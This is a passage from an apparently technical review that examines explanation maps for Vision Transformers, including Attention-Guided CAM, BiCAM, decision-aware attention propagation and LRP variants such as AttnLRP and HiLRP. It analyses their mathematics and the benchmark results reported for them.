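The gradient still flows along the residual connection, because that connection bypasses the attention module, and the class scores stay the same. The hooks can be tested quickly by checking that the gradients in the other 196 rows are zero in every layer, as they must be. Leem and Seo do not compare the two gradients, so a study that uses AG-CAM should state which one its code computes.

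### What the sigmoid does to the attention

Suppose one of the class token's 197 logits is 5 and the other 196 are 0.

| Token | Logit | Attention weight | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The peak | 5 | 0.431 | 0.993 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0.0029 | 0.500 |

The peak has 148 times the attention weight of any other token, but only about twice the sigmoid value. Suppose the peak is a patch of grass with a gradient of 0.1, and one of the other tokens is a dog's ear with a logit of 0 and a gradient of 1. Multiplying weight by gradient gives 0.043 for the grass and 0.003 for the ear, which makes the grass about 15 times as bright. AG-CAM gives 0.099 for the grass and 0.5 for the ear, which makes the ear about five times as bright.

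The first map is closer to what happened in that head, where the grass contributed more than the ear, although the second map looks better. AG-CAM's values are closer to how much the score would rise if the class token attended more to each patch.

In a more extreme head, where one token's logit is 15 and the others are 0, that token gets 99.99% of the attention and the class token receives almost nothing from the other 196 tokens. AG-CAM still multiplies their gradients by 0.5.

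Because $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the sigmoid never exceeds 1, a positive logit can at most double a patch's value compared with a logit of 0. For ordinary patches, with logits between −1 and 1, the sigmoid varies only from 0.27 to 0.73, so most of the differences in their brightness come from the gradients rather than attention.

Leem and Seo do not test how much the sigmoid term adds to the finished map. They compare sigmoid with softmax only on attention summed over all layers and heads, without gradients, where the sigmoid version has lower peaks. In the Grad-SAM experiments on text, the attention weights added little to the positive gradient, so the sigmoid's contribution could be small too. Repeating the tests without the sigmoid term, or with the attention weights in its place, would help show whether it is.

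The paper also justifies the sigmoid as order-preserving, since a token with a larger softmax value also has a larger sigmoid value. This is true within one row but can fail between rows, because an attention weight depends on all the logits in its row and a sigmoid value on only one. For example, a logit of 2 always has a sigmoid value of 0.88, but its attention weight is 0.036 if the other logits in the row are all 0 and 0.002 if they are all 3. Order between rows matters because AG-CAM adds up 144 of them.

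### A dependence on numbers the model ignores

The sigmoid also makes the map depend on shifts in the logits that don't affect the prediction. Adding the same constant to every logit in a row changes the sigmoid values, but the attention weights, outputs and gradients stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The next table adds a constant to the row from the example above.

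| Constant added | Peak's sigmoid | Others' sigmoid | Sigmoid ratio | Attention-weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 147 | 148 |
| −5 | 0.500 | 0.0067 | 75 | 148 |
| 0 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 2.0 | 148 |
| +5 | 0.99995 | 0.993 | 1.007 | 148 |

When the logits are very negative, the sigmoid behaves like the exponential in softmax, and AG-CAM becomes weight times gradient, with all its peaks. When the logits are high, the sigmoid is close to 1 everywhere, and the map uses only the gradients. The level of the logits determines where AG-CAM falls between these two extremes.

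This can happen in a real Vision Transformer because each key includes a learned bias vector $b$, which adds $q\cdot b/\sqrt{64}$ to every logit in the row of a token with query $q$. Two models that differ only in this bias give identical scores for every image but can have different AG-CAM maps. The bias may be small in practice, since it gets no gradient in training. But the keys of one image can also share a large component, which shifts a whole row in the same way.

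Subtracting each row's average logit before the sigmoid would remove the dependence, but the result would be a new method, and the published scores would not apply to it.

### Does the gradient match the sigmoid map?

Grad-CAM multiplies values by gradients with respect to those same values. AG-CAM instead multiplies sigmoid values by gradients with respect to the attention weights. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid values would also include the derivative of the attention weights with respect to the sigmoid values as a factor.

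Leem and Seo leave this factor out because it would amplify the peaks. They also argue that leaving it out makes little difference because the factor is close to 1, so the map still explains the model faithfully. These two arguments conflict, since a factor close to 1 would barely amplify the peaks. The supplement bases the second argument on the assumption that attention scores vary smoothly, "like power law", but has a question mark where the reference should be.

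The paper never evaluates the factor, so the arithmetic below is an independent check rather than part of its argument. The supplement first reduces the derivative to its diagonal, which describes how each token's attention weight changes with its own sigmoid value. The argument then needs

$$\frac{A_j(1-A_j)}{\sigma_j(1-\sigma_j)}\approx 1,$$

where $A_j$ is the token's attention weight and $\sigma_j$ its sigmoid value.

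| Row of 197 logits | Token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | any | 0.020 |
| One 5, the rest 0 | the peak | 37 |
| One 5, the rest 0 | any other | 0.012 |

None of these ratios is near 1. In the row with a peak, the peak's ratio is about 3,200 times that of the other tokens, so leaving the ratios out changes the map's shape. If the ratio were 0.02 for every token, leaving it out would not change the shape, because scaling the map removes any constant factor.

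The ratio can be close to 1 throughout a row, but this doesn't help the method. It happens if the exponentials of the logits add up to about 1 and no single token dominates. Each sigmoid value is then almost equal to the attention weight, so the sigmoid no longer flattens the peaks. The ratio is also close to 1 if all 197 logits are near 5.3, but then every sigmoid value is about 0.995 and there are no peaks to flatten.

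Reducing the derivative to its diagonal causes a separate error, because it leaves out the effect of one logit on the other tokens' attention weights. The supplement ignores these changes because each one is small compared with the diagonal entry. With 197 equal logits, each is indeed 196 times smaller. But there are 196 of them, and they always add up to exactly minus the diagonal entry. With them included, the true gradient for the sigmoid values is the logit gradient from the previous section divided by the slope of the sigmoid:

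$$\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial \sigma_j} = \frac{A_j}{\sigma_j(1-\sigma_j)}\Big(G_j-\sum_m A_mG_m\Big).$$

The subtracted sum can change the gradient's sign. Suppose attention is spread evenly, and half the tokens have a gradient of 1 and the other half a gradient of 3. The average is 2, so more attention to a token in the first half would take attention from tokens with larger gradients and lower the class score. Its true gradient is negative, and a ReLU would remove it. AG-CAM keeps it, a third as bright as a token in the second half.

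The AG-CAM formula is therefore a design choice, and its derivation does not show that the method is faithful. The evidence for the formula comes from how the maps perform in tests.

### Locating objects

Leem and Seo tested a ViT-Base on three collections of photographs with human-drawn boxes. For the ImageNet validation set, they used timm's pretrained weights unchanged. They fine-tuned the model for 60 epochs before testing it on the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set, and for 500 epochs before testing it on the test set of CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Each method produced a 14 by 14 map for the same model. They enlarged each map, scaled its values to run from 0 to 1, kept everything above 0.5, and drew boxes around the connected regions.

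Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and human-drawn boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the share of the marked area that lies inside the human-drawn box, and recall is the share of that box that the map marks. The table shows the ImageNet results from the paper and its supplement, along with the removal score (the area between the two removal curves).

| Map | Pixel accuracy | Overlap | Precision | Recall | Removal score |
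|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-CAM | 0.734 | 0.521 | 0.830 | 0.628 | 0.369 |
| Attention rollout | 0.621 | 0.360 | 0.733 | 0.466 | 0.269 |
| Relevance method | 0.586 | 0.203 | 0.911 | 0.218 | 0.340 |
| Partial LRP | 0.596 | 0.230 | 0.830 | 0.254 | 0.270 |
| Full LRP | 0.499 | 0.256 | 0.489 | 0.512 | 0.015 |
| Raw attention, all layers | 0.508 | 0.089 | 0.477 | 0.108 | 0.190 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.514 | 0.065 | 0.604 | 0.071 | 0.069 |

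Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a score backwards from the output through the network. The relevance method, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, adapts LRP to transformers and combines it with gradients.

AG-CAM has the best overlap by a wide margin. The relevance method is more precise because it marks a small, noticeable part of the object and little else. In the example images, AG-CAM usually covered the whole animal and also found several animals of the same class when they were far apart.

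The Grad-CAM result is hard to interpret because the supplement cites only the original Grad-CAM paper for the method, as do most of the papers that Wall and colleagues audited. The very low scores may come from the choice of tensor or layer, since a Grad-CAM baseline did much better in the CDAM experiments.

The table has no baseline that ignores the image, but its figures are enough for a rough estimate of one. The Grad-CAM map marked only about 7% of the box and still got 51% of the pixels right, so about half of an average image must lie outside the box. Marking the entire image as the object would then give an overlap of about 0.5. The last column below gives the same estimate for each dataset, calculated from the relevance method's scores.

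| Dataset | Rollout | Relevance method | AG-CAM | Whole image marked (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.360 | 0.203 | 0.521 | 0.5 |
| VOC, images with one class | 0.165 | 0.157 | 0.534 | 0.5 |
| CUB | 0.310 | 0.200 | 0.584 | 0.4 |
| VOC, images with several classes | 0.098 | 0.122 | 0.375 | 0.3 |

On ImageNet and single-class VOC images, AG-CAM's overlap is barely higher than marking the whole image would give, so overlap is a poor measure when objects fill half the picture. The maps still separate object from background. On ImageNet, AG-CAM's precision is 0.830 and its pixel accuracy is 0.734, while marking everything would give about 0.5 for both. The bird photographs are stronger evidence because the boxes are smaller and AG-CAM's overlap is higher.

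The last row covers 1,986 VOC images with 4,514 class labels, which Leem and Seo reported in the supplement rather than in their main comparison. These images are the best test of whether a map follows the requested class, because marking the most prominent object is not enough. AG-CAM's overlap was about three times that of the relevance method, which is also class-specific. But its precision was only 0.582, compared with 0.817 on images with one class, so much of the marked area lay outside the right object. Rollout was at a disadvantage because it produces only one map per image, which the researchers compared with each class's boxes in turn.

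### The fixed threshold and the missing images

Keeping only values above 0.5 favours flat maps. Suppose a map gives one patch a value of 1, sixty patches on the dog a value of 0.4, and the background 0. At a threshold of 0.5, the predicted object is a single patch. At 0.3, it is the whole dog. AG-CAM's sigmoid reduces peaks like this one, which make a map fail at 0.5.

Recall divided by precision roughly gives the area each method marked as a share of the human-drawn box. On ImageNet, this was about 24% for the relevance method, 64% for rollout and 76% for AG-CAM. A region 24% as large as the box can't have an overlap above 0.24, so the relevance method's 0.203 is close to the best possible for the area it marked. A lower threshold might have raised its score considerably.

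The original tests of CAM and Grad-CAM used much lower thresholds. A fairer comparison would choose the best threshold for each method on held-out images, or report overlap across all thresholds. The result shows that AG-CAM maps are convenient to use with a threshold of 0.5, but not how much better they are at ranking object patches above background patches.

Leem and Seo also excluded every image that the model misclassified from the localisation tests, on the grounds that heat maps are unreliable in such cases. This makes sense if the aim is to find objects, since the heat map from a model that classifies a dog as a sofa may reveal little about where the dog is. It makes less sense for an explanation method, because people often want a heat map because the model was wrong. A faithful map for "sofa" would show which parts of the image led to the error, but a localisation test cannot score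 it because no human-drawn box can serve as the right answer. The published overlap figures therefore do not measure how AG-CAM behaves on errors.

### The removal test

The removal test uses only a map's ranking of the pixels, so neither the threshold nor the flatness of the map affects it. Leem and Seo removed pixels from ImageNet images, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and recorded the probability of the correct class as pixels were removed. The table gives the area under each probability curve.

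| Map | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| Relevance method | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |

AG-CAM again scores highest, but by a much smaller margin. Its removal score is only 8% higher than the relevance method's, whereas its overlap was 2.6 times as high. AG-CAM therefore improves on the relevance method mostly in plausibility. Leem and Seo write that this result "guarantees the better faithfulness" of their maps, but that claim is too strong for a difference of 0.029 on one model, reported without a margin of error.

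The other methods show that overlap can be a poor guide to faithfulness, so even a large gain in overlap doesn't replace a removal test. Rollout scores higher than the relevance method on overlap but lower on removal. Full LRP has a higher overlap than partial LRP, but its removal score is almost zero. Across the seven maps in the ImageNet table, the rank correlation between overlap and removal score is 0.43. Between precision and removal score it is 0.79, perhaps because both depend heavily on where the brightest patches are. Seven methods are too few for a firm conclusion about these correlations.

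Removal scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, which the paper does not specify. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine replacements on a Vision Transformer and found deletion scores too sensitive to the choice to be reliable. Poolpol and colleagues saw the same problem with Grad-SAM in their breast MRI study. When they replaced patches with black, Grad-SAM's deletion score was nearly the same as a random ranking's (0.352 against 0.355, where lower is better). When they blocked attention to the patches instead, Grad-SAM was clearly better than random (0.412 against 0.512). AG-CAM's small lead over the relevance method could therefore shrink or grow with a different replacement.

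*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) introduces a different measure, SaCo, which compares groups of pixels by their effect on the prediction. It finds that attention-based maps are generally more faithful than others, and more so when they use gradients and combine several layers. AG-CAM does both, so the finding supports those parts of its design, but it isn't evidence for the sigmoid in particular.

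### Results on other models

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026), which introduces a later method called BiCAM, reports ImageNet scores for AG-CAM that match the original ones to all four digits, so they add no independent confirmation.

In a more informative test, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, adapted Leem and Seo's public code to compare two ViT-B/16 models, both trained with DeiT-3, an improved training recipe. One model used standard attention, and the other used QUEST, a variant that scales every key to length 1 so that no token can attract attention just by having a long key. They followed the original evaluation protocol on ImageNet, including the threshold of 0.5.

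| Model | Pixel accuracy | Overlap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original timm model | 0.734 | 0.521 | not given |
| DeiT-3, standard attention | 0.652 | 0.355 | 82.7% |
| DeiT-3, QUEST attention | 0.708 | 0.535 | 83.2% |

With standard attention, a model of the same size and design got an overlap of 0.355 instead of 0.521. AG-CAM's localisation score therefore depends on the trained model as well as the method, and it may not carry over to a new set of weights.

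Govindarajan and colleagues interpret the difference between their two models as a sign that standard attention concentrates on a few parts or instances of an object, while QUEST spreads attention more evenly. They support this with an experiment on a photograph of several macaws. The standard model's map highlighted only some of the birds, and adding noise to that region made the model misclassify the image. The QUEST model still recognised macaws when noise covered some of them.

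If their interpretation is right, the lower overlap is correct. When a model recognises macaws from two birds, its map should mark only those two, though the map will score lower on a localisation test for leaving out the rest. A plausible map can also accompany a wrong answer. When noise covered the first group of birds in the same photograph, the standard model's map moved to the remaining ones, but its prediction was still wrong.

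One photograph is too little evidence to compare the two models, and AG-CAM may account for part of the gap in overlap. QUEST changes the size and level of the attention logits, and AG-CAM's sigmoid is sensitive to both. Even if two models relied on the same patches to the same degree, one could have a flatter map and so a larger area above 0.5. Repeating the noise experiment on many images would show whether the two models differ in how many parts of an object they need, because its outcome depends on the predictions and not on the sigmoid.

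## Later methods that keep negative evidence or conserve relevance

Attention-Guided CAM sets negative gradients to zero, so its maps cannot show that a patch counts against a class. Its values also do not add up to the class score or to anything else the model computes, so a brightness of 0.4 has no definite meaning. BiCAM keeps the negative evidence, and relevance propagation tries to divide the class score among the patches.

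### BiCAM step by step

Su and Luo built BiCAM to show evidence for and against a class in one map. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses the signs. For ViT-B/16, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take layers 5 to 12, the last two thirds of the network.
2. In each head, divide the class token's logits by a temperature of 2 before the softmax, which gives softened weights $\alpha_{0j}$.
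3. Backpropagate the class score to the class token's head output $O_0$, and take the dot product of that gradient with each value vector $V_j$.
4. Multiply the results by the softened weights and add them up over heads and layers, without a ReLU.

$$M^c_j = \sum_{\ell=5}^{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{0j}\Big(\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial O^{(\ell,h)}_0}\cdot V^{(\ell,h)}_j\Big),\qquad \alpha_0 = \text{softmax}(S_0/2)$$

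By the chain-rule result from the section on hooks, the bracket equals $G_{0j}$, the gradient for the attention weight. BiCAM is therefore weight times gradient with softened weights and the signs left in. The code for Attention-Guided CAM needs only a different loop:

```python
heat = torch.zeros(197)
for i in range(4, 12):                         # layers 5 to 12
    S = (q[i][:, :, :1] * model.blocks[i].attn.scale) @ k[i].transpose(-2, -1)
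    heat += ((S / 2).softmax(-1) * G[i][:, :, :1]).sum(dim=(0, 1, 2)).detach()
heat = heat[1:].reshape(14, 14)                # above 0: for, below 0: against
```

Halving the logits flattens the attention less than a sigmoid does. In the earlier row with one logit of 5 and 196 of 0, the ratio of the peak to each other token falls from 148 to 12, compared with 2 for the sigmoid. The patch of grass and the dog's ear from that example are almost equally bright, at 0.0059 and 0.0048. The softened softmax still depends only on differences between logits, so adding a constant to a row does not change a BiCAM map.

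Su and Luo point out that a negative value describes the effect of a very small change. It does not predict how the score would change if the zebra were missing from the photograph.

### How BiCAM scored

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with Attention-Guided CAM on ViT-B/16. For VOC and COCO, they computed the localisation scores from only the positive part of BiCAM's map, and the removal scores from images with two classes.

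| Data | Map | Pixel accuracy | Overlap | Precision | Recall | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AG-CAM | 0.734 | 0.521 | 0.830 | 0.628 | 0.369 |
| ImageNet | BiCAM | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.590 | 0.929 | 0.382 |
| VOC | AG-CAM | 0.856 | 0.356 | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.427 |
| VOC | BiCAM | 0.856 | 0.370 | 0.610 | 0.586 | 0.463 |
| COCO | AG-CAM | 0.874 | 0.281 | 0.421 | 0.628 | 0.414 |
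| COCO | BiCAM | 0.871 | 0.297 | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.441 |

The higher ImageNet overlap is not evidence of better localisation. Dividing recall by precision shows that BiCAM marked an area about 1.6 times the size of the human-drawn box, or roughly four fifths of an average image. Marking the whole image would give an overlap of about 0.5.

The threshold probably causes this. On ImageNet, Su and Luo scored the signed map as a whole, scaling it to run from 0 to 1 and keeping values above 0.5. If a map runs from −2 to 1, scaling moves zero to 0.67, so every patch above −0.5 counts as part of the object, including some with negative values. On VOC and COCO, where they scored the positive part separately, BiCAM has higher precision than Attention-Guided CAM.

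The ImageNet removal scores may not be comparable either. The baseline figures match those in the 2024 paper, where Leem and Seo removed pixels. Su and Luo instead set whole patches to zero, one at a time, and this change in procedure could produce a difference of 0.013. The VOC and COCO results are better evidence because they do not repeat published figures and BiCAM leads by more, 0.036 on VOC and 0.027 on COCO.

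Su and Luo also compared the negative part of the map with the boxes of the other objects in the image. The overlap was 0.259 on VOC but only 0.114 on COCO. The COCO figure gives little support to their view that negative regions mark competing objects.

They chose the number of layers and the temperature by testing variants on VOC:

| Layers used | Temperature | Overlap | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
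| 12 | 2 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| **8** | **2** | **0.370** | **0.463** |
| 4 | 2 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

The published settings, in bold, have the best overlap, but using all 12 layers or a temperature of 3 gives a better removal score. Judging by these tests, Su and Luo chose the more plausible map over the more faithful one. They say that early layers add noise, which fits the overlap figures but not the removal scores. The choice also favours BiCAM in the VOC comparison, because they chose the settings on the same dataset they used for the final scores.

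Softening the model's attention raises the overlap from 0.105 to 0.370 but the removal score only from 0.447 to 0.463, so most of the gain comes from how the map's values compare with a fixed threshold. At a temperature of 3 the overlap falls again, which Su and Luo attribute to too much smoothing. However, recall falls to 0.259 while precision rises to 0.679, so the marked area shrinks, which smoothing alone doesn't obviously explain.

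Su and Luo summarize a signed map by dividing the sum of its positive values by the absolute value of the sum of its negative values. They found that this ratio rises when an attacker alters an image slightly to cause a wrong prediction. The increase separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they define the increase relative to the clean original, which a defender normally doesn't have. They did not compare the ratio with dedicated detectors or test it against attackers who know about it.

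### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

Attention rollout follows paths through the layers but gives the same map for every class. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, make it class-specific by inserting a Grad-CAM map into every layer. They scale the Grad-CAM values for the predicted class to run from 0 to 1, which gives each patch a prior $d_j$, and set the class token's prior to 1. Every entry of the rollout matrix is then multiplied by two priors, and each row rescaled to sum to 1:

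$$T_{ij} = \frac{(\bar A_{ij}+I_{ij})\,d_i d_j}{\sum_m (\bar A_{im}+I_{im})\,d_i d_m} = \frac{(\bar A_{ij}+I_{ij})\,d_j}{\sum_m (\bar A_{im}+I_{im})\,d_m}$$

The factor $d_i$ in the product $d_id_j$ cancels, as the second form shows, so the map depends only on $d_j$, the prior of the token that supplies the information. Jo and colleagues justify the product by saying that both tokens should carry evidence for the class, but they confirmed that using $d_j$ alone gives identical results. Using $d_j$ alone is also safer in code, because scaling gives at least one patch a prior of exactly 0, and with the product, that patch's whole row becomes zero divided by zero.

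In the two-layer example from the section on rollout, patch 1 scored 0.285 and patch 2 scored 0.335. If Grad-CAM gives them priors of 1 and 0.2, decision-aware propagation yields 0.395 and 0.069, which reverses their order. Multiplying the finished map from ordinary rollout by the same priors yields 0.285 and 0.067, which is not very different.

Jo and colleagues tested several models on 800 ImageNet training images, four from each of 200 classes. The table gives the results for ViT-B. The last column is the share of the original class probability that remains when the input contains only the top tenth of the patches.

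| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Class sensitivity | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 | 0.273 |
| Relevance method | 0.309 | 0.703 | 0.027 | 0.437 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 | 0.570 |
| CDAM | 0.484 | 0.745 | 0.303 | 0.549 |
| AG-CAM | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.110 | 0.673 |
| Decision-aware propagation | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 | 0.633 |

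The method clearly beats rollout, but on deletion and class sensitivity it scores almost the same as Grad-CAM, which it uses as its prior. Attention-Guided CAM does better on the three columns that measure the model's output. Multiplying the prior into the finished rollout map gives a class sensitivity of 0.252 and keeps 0.629 of the probability, so inserting the prior into every layer adds very little on these measures. Inserting it into every layer makes the intermediate maps much more similar to the final one, but this is expected because the same prior shapes them all.

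Class sensitivity compares the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up using their rank correlation $\rho$. The printed formula, $1-\rho/2$, would give 0.5 for identical maps, but rollout, which produces the same map for both classes, scores 0.000, so the figures must follow $(1-\rho)/2$. The correlation is then about 0.78 for Attention-Guided CAM and 0.48 for decision-aware propagation. A lower correlation is not necessarily better, because a model may well use the same patches for two similar dog breeds.

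On ViT-Tiny, the smallest model, the method did worse than plain rollout on deletion (0.200 against 0.187) and insertion (0.510 against 0.533). Jo and colleagues suggest that small models have less reliable attention, but the prior is the more likely cause, because rollout uses only attention and Grad-CAM did even worse than the method (0.211 and 0.494).

### Relevance propagation and the conservation rule

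Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the principle behind it as conservation, meaning that the contributions in every layer add up to the score. In a layer that computes $y_i=\sum_j w_{ij}a_j$, each output's relevance goes to the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

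$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}a_j}{\sum_m w_{im}a_m}\,R_i,\qquad \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = s_c$$

Suppose two neurons have relevances of 6 and −2, their contributions to a class score of 4. If the first neuron has a value of 3, the sum of 2 and 1 from the layer below, its relevance is divided in the same proportion and it passes back 4 and 2. The total is still 4 + 2 − 2 = 4. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it passes each neuron's relevance back unchanged.

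Conservation expresses relevance in units of the score, so a patch with relevance 0.5 accounts for 0.5 of the score. Conserved values can still be unfaithful to the model. For example, giving each of the 196 patches 1/196 of the score would conserve relevance perfectly without showing which patches influenced the score. In practice, conservation is only approximate because learned bias terms absorb part of the relevance. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers also violate conservation because they ignore the position embeddings.

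Attention causes a further problem because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image, the attention weights and the values. For $y=uv$, the proportional rule credits $u$ and $v$ each with all of $y$, so the relevance doubles. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, rescales the two factors' relevance totals so that they add up to the incoming relevance. In a plain product the totals are equal, so each factor gets half.

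Their method applies the same rescaling to residual connections. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, the proportional rule gives its branches relevances of 1,000 and −999, which add up correctly but are large enough to dominate all other relevances. Rescaling gives each branch about 0.5. This solves the numerical problem, but the branch that lowered the output now has positive relevance.

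The finished map does not conserve relevance. For each layer, the method multiplies the relevance of the attention weights by their gradients, discards negative values, averages over heads and adds the identity matrix. It then multiplies the layers' matrices together, as in rollout. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object in *AttnLRP* that multiplying by the gradient yields something close to a squared relevance. If the relevance of a weight were $A_{ij}G_{ij}$, multiplying it by the gradient again would give $A_{ij}G_{ij}^2$, which is positive even for a patch that counts against the class.

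The method still did well in its original tests on ImageNet. Chefer and colleagues averaged the model's accuracy as they removed pixels. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, the average was 17.0%, compared with 20.1% for rollout (lower is better). When they removed the least relevant first, it was 54.2%, compared with 53.1% (higher is better). Using only the last layer gave 18.0% and 52.4%, so the other eleven layers contribute only a small part of the result.

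In Chefer and colleagues' segmentation test, the relevance method also beat rollout on overlap, 62.0% to 55.4%. Leem and Seo found the opposite, with the relevance method at 0.203 and rollout at 0.360. The two tests used different images and human labels, but they also used different thresholds. Chefer and colleagues thresholded each map at its own mean, which does not penalise a map for having a few high peaks. The reversal supports the earlier objection to a fixed threshold of 0.5.

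### AttnLRP's rules for products and softmax

Achtibat and colleagues wanted relevance to pass through every operation in a transformer, including the softmax. AttnLRP divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product and passes it through layer normalisation unchanged. For the softmax, it uses a linear approximation around the current logits. Substituting the derivative of the softmax into the rule gives

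$$R(S_{ij}) = S_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij}\sum_m R(A_{im})\Big).$$

A positive logit gets positive relevance if its attention weight has a larger share of the row's relevance than of the row's attention. This rule does not conserve relevance in general. If all logits in a row are equal, their relevances sum to zero, regardless of how much relevance the row received. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing amount to a bias term that belongs to no input.

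The equal split has a different weakness. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rules can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. For example, computing the product $uvw$ as $(uv)w$ gives $w$ half the relevance and $u$ a quarter, while computing it as $u(vw)$ gives $u$ half and $w$ a quarter.

The same paper revisits a simpler rule, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. The resulting relevance scores are significantly closer to the effect of removing one input at a time. CP-LRP can show what a head took from a patch, but not why the head attended to it.

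### Models without a class-token row

Rollout, Attention-Guided CAM and BiCAM all use the class token's row of an attention matrix, and many newer models have no such row. The Swin Transformer averages its final patch tokens instead of using a class token. It computes attention separately within windows of 7 by 7 tokens, so each window has its own 49 by 49 matrix. It also merges neighbouring tokens between stages, so a 224 by 224 pixel image has 3,136 tokens in the first stage and 49 in the last. Rollout cannot multiply matrices covering all tokens from different stages because their sizes do not match.

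These obstacles rule out the standard formula, but an adaptation may still be possible. One could put the window matrices into a large matrix with zeros elsewhere, describe each merge with a rectangular matrix, and average over the final tokens. This would be a new method, and its design choices would need testing. Su and Luo adapted BiCAM to Swin by using the last two stages and the averaged output, but they show only example images for this version.

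Linear attention removes the matrix itself. It replaces the softmax with a function $\phi$ that acts on queries and keys separately:

$$O_i = \frac{\phi(Q_i)\big(\sum_j \phi(K_j)^\top V_j\big)}{\phi(Q_i)\cdot\sum_j \phi(K_j)}$$

The model computes the two sums once and reuses them for every token, so linear attention takes little compute for large images. It never builds a table of token-to-token weights, so there is none for a hook to save. One can reconstruct the implied weights from the queries and keys, but without a class token there is still no single row to draw.

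The method Liao, Gao and Zhang (2025) present in *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* has the same limit. Their method splits the class token's attention output into one piece per patch in every layer and adds up the weighted pieces. They list reducing its dependence on the class token as future work.

### HiLRP's four operation types

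Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend relevance propagation to such models in *HiLRP*. They argue that the models differ mainly in how they arrange a few basic operations, so one rule per type of operation is enough.

| Operation type | Examples | Rule for relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | query, key and value projections; merging patches | divide in proportion to contributions |
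| Product of two activations | attention weights times values | hold one factor constant and use the other |
| Normalisation or gate | softmax, layer normalisation | hold the denominator or gate constant |
| Reindexing | splitting heads, forming or shifting windows | copy to the original position |

If every step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps, so a new model needs a new derivation only if it contains a fifth type of operation. Patch merging needs no rule of its own because it is a linear map applied after concatenating four neighbouring tokens. In code, most of the rules can be implemented by detaching a tensor from the gradient computation. One backward pass then gives the relevance of each input as the input multiplied by its modified gradient.

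The HiLRP paper describes the method as the first known unified framework for these architectures. The general idea has a precedent in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which presents a model-agnostic form of LRP that works on the operations PyTorch and similar libraries record for the backward pass.

HiLRP holds the attention weights constant. In an ablation, this kept 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. The next table uses 100 images to compare HiLRP with AttnLRP extended to models for which AttnLRP has no specific rules. The pointing score is accuracy in the pointing game. The sum is the total relevance of the pixels divided by the class score, so 1 would be exact conservation.

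| Model | Grad-CAM, pointing | Extended AttnLRP, pointing | Extended AttnLRP, sum | HiLRP, pointing | HiLRP, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |

The zeros have the same cause as CDAM's rounding noise on raw tokens, and treating the denominator in the normalisation as a constant prevents the zeros. Extended AttnLRP's values no longer add up to the class score on EfficientViT-B2, but they still point to the object in 93% of images, so a localisation test cannot detect this failure.

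HiLRP's pixel relevance sums to well below the class score, accounting for only 35% of it on EfficientViT-B2. The HiLRP paper describes conservation as exact for tokens but approximate for pixels, because the convolutions and patch embedding use a rule that gives positive weights extra influence to make the map less noisy. The amount of extra influence is tuned, with a default of 25% and a value of 5% in EfficientViT's convolutions. On EfficientViT-B2, it affects the total relevance as well as the map's appearance.

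The method is also less convincing on the plain ViT-B, where its pointing score was 0.70, compared with 0.78 for AttnLRP and 0.93 for Grad-CAM. Its authors suggest that global attention spreads relevance over many patches, but they did not test this. The pointing game measures plausibility, so these scores don't show which of the three maps best describes ViT-B.

### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

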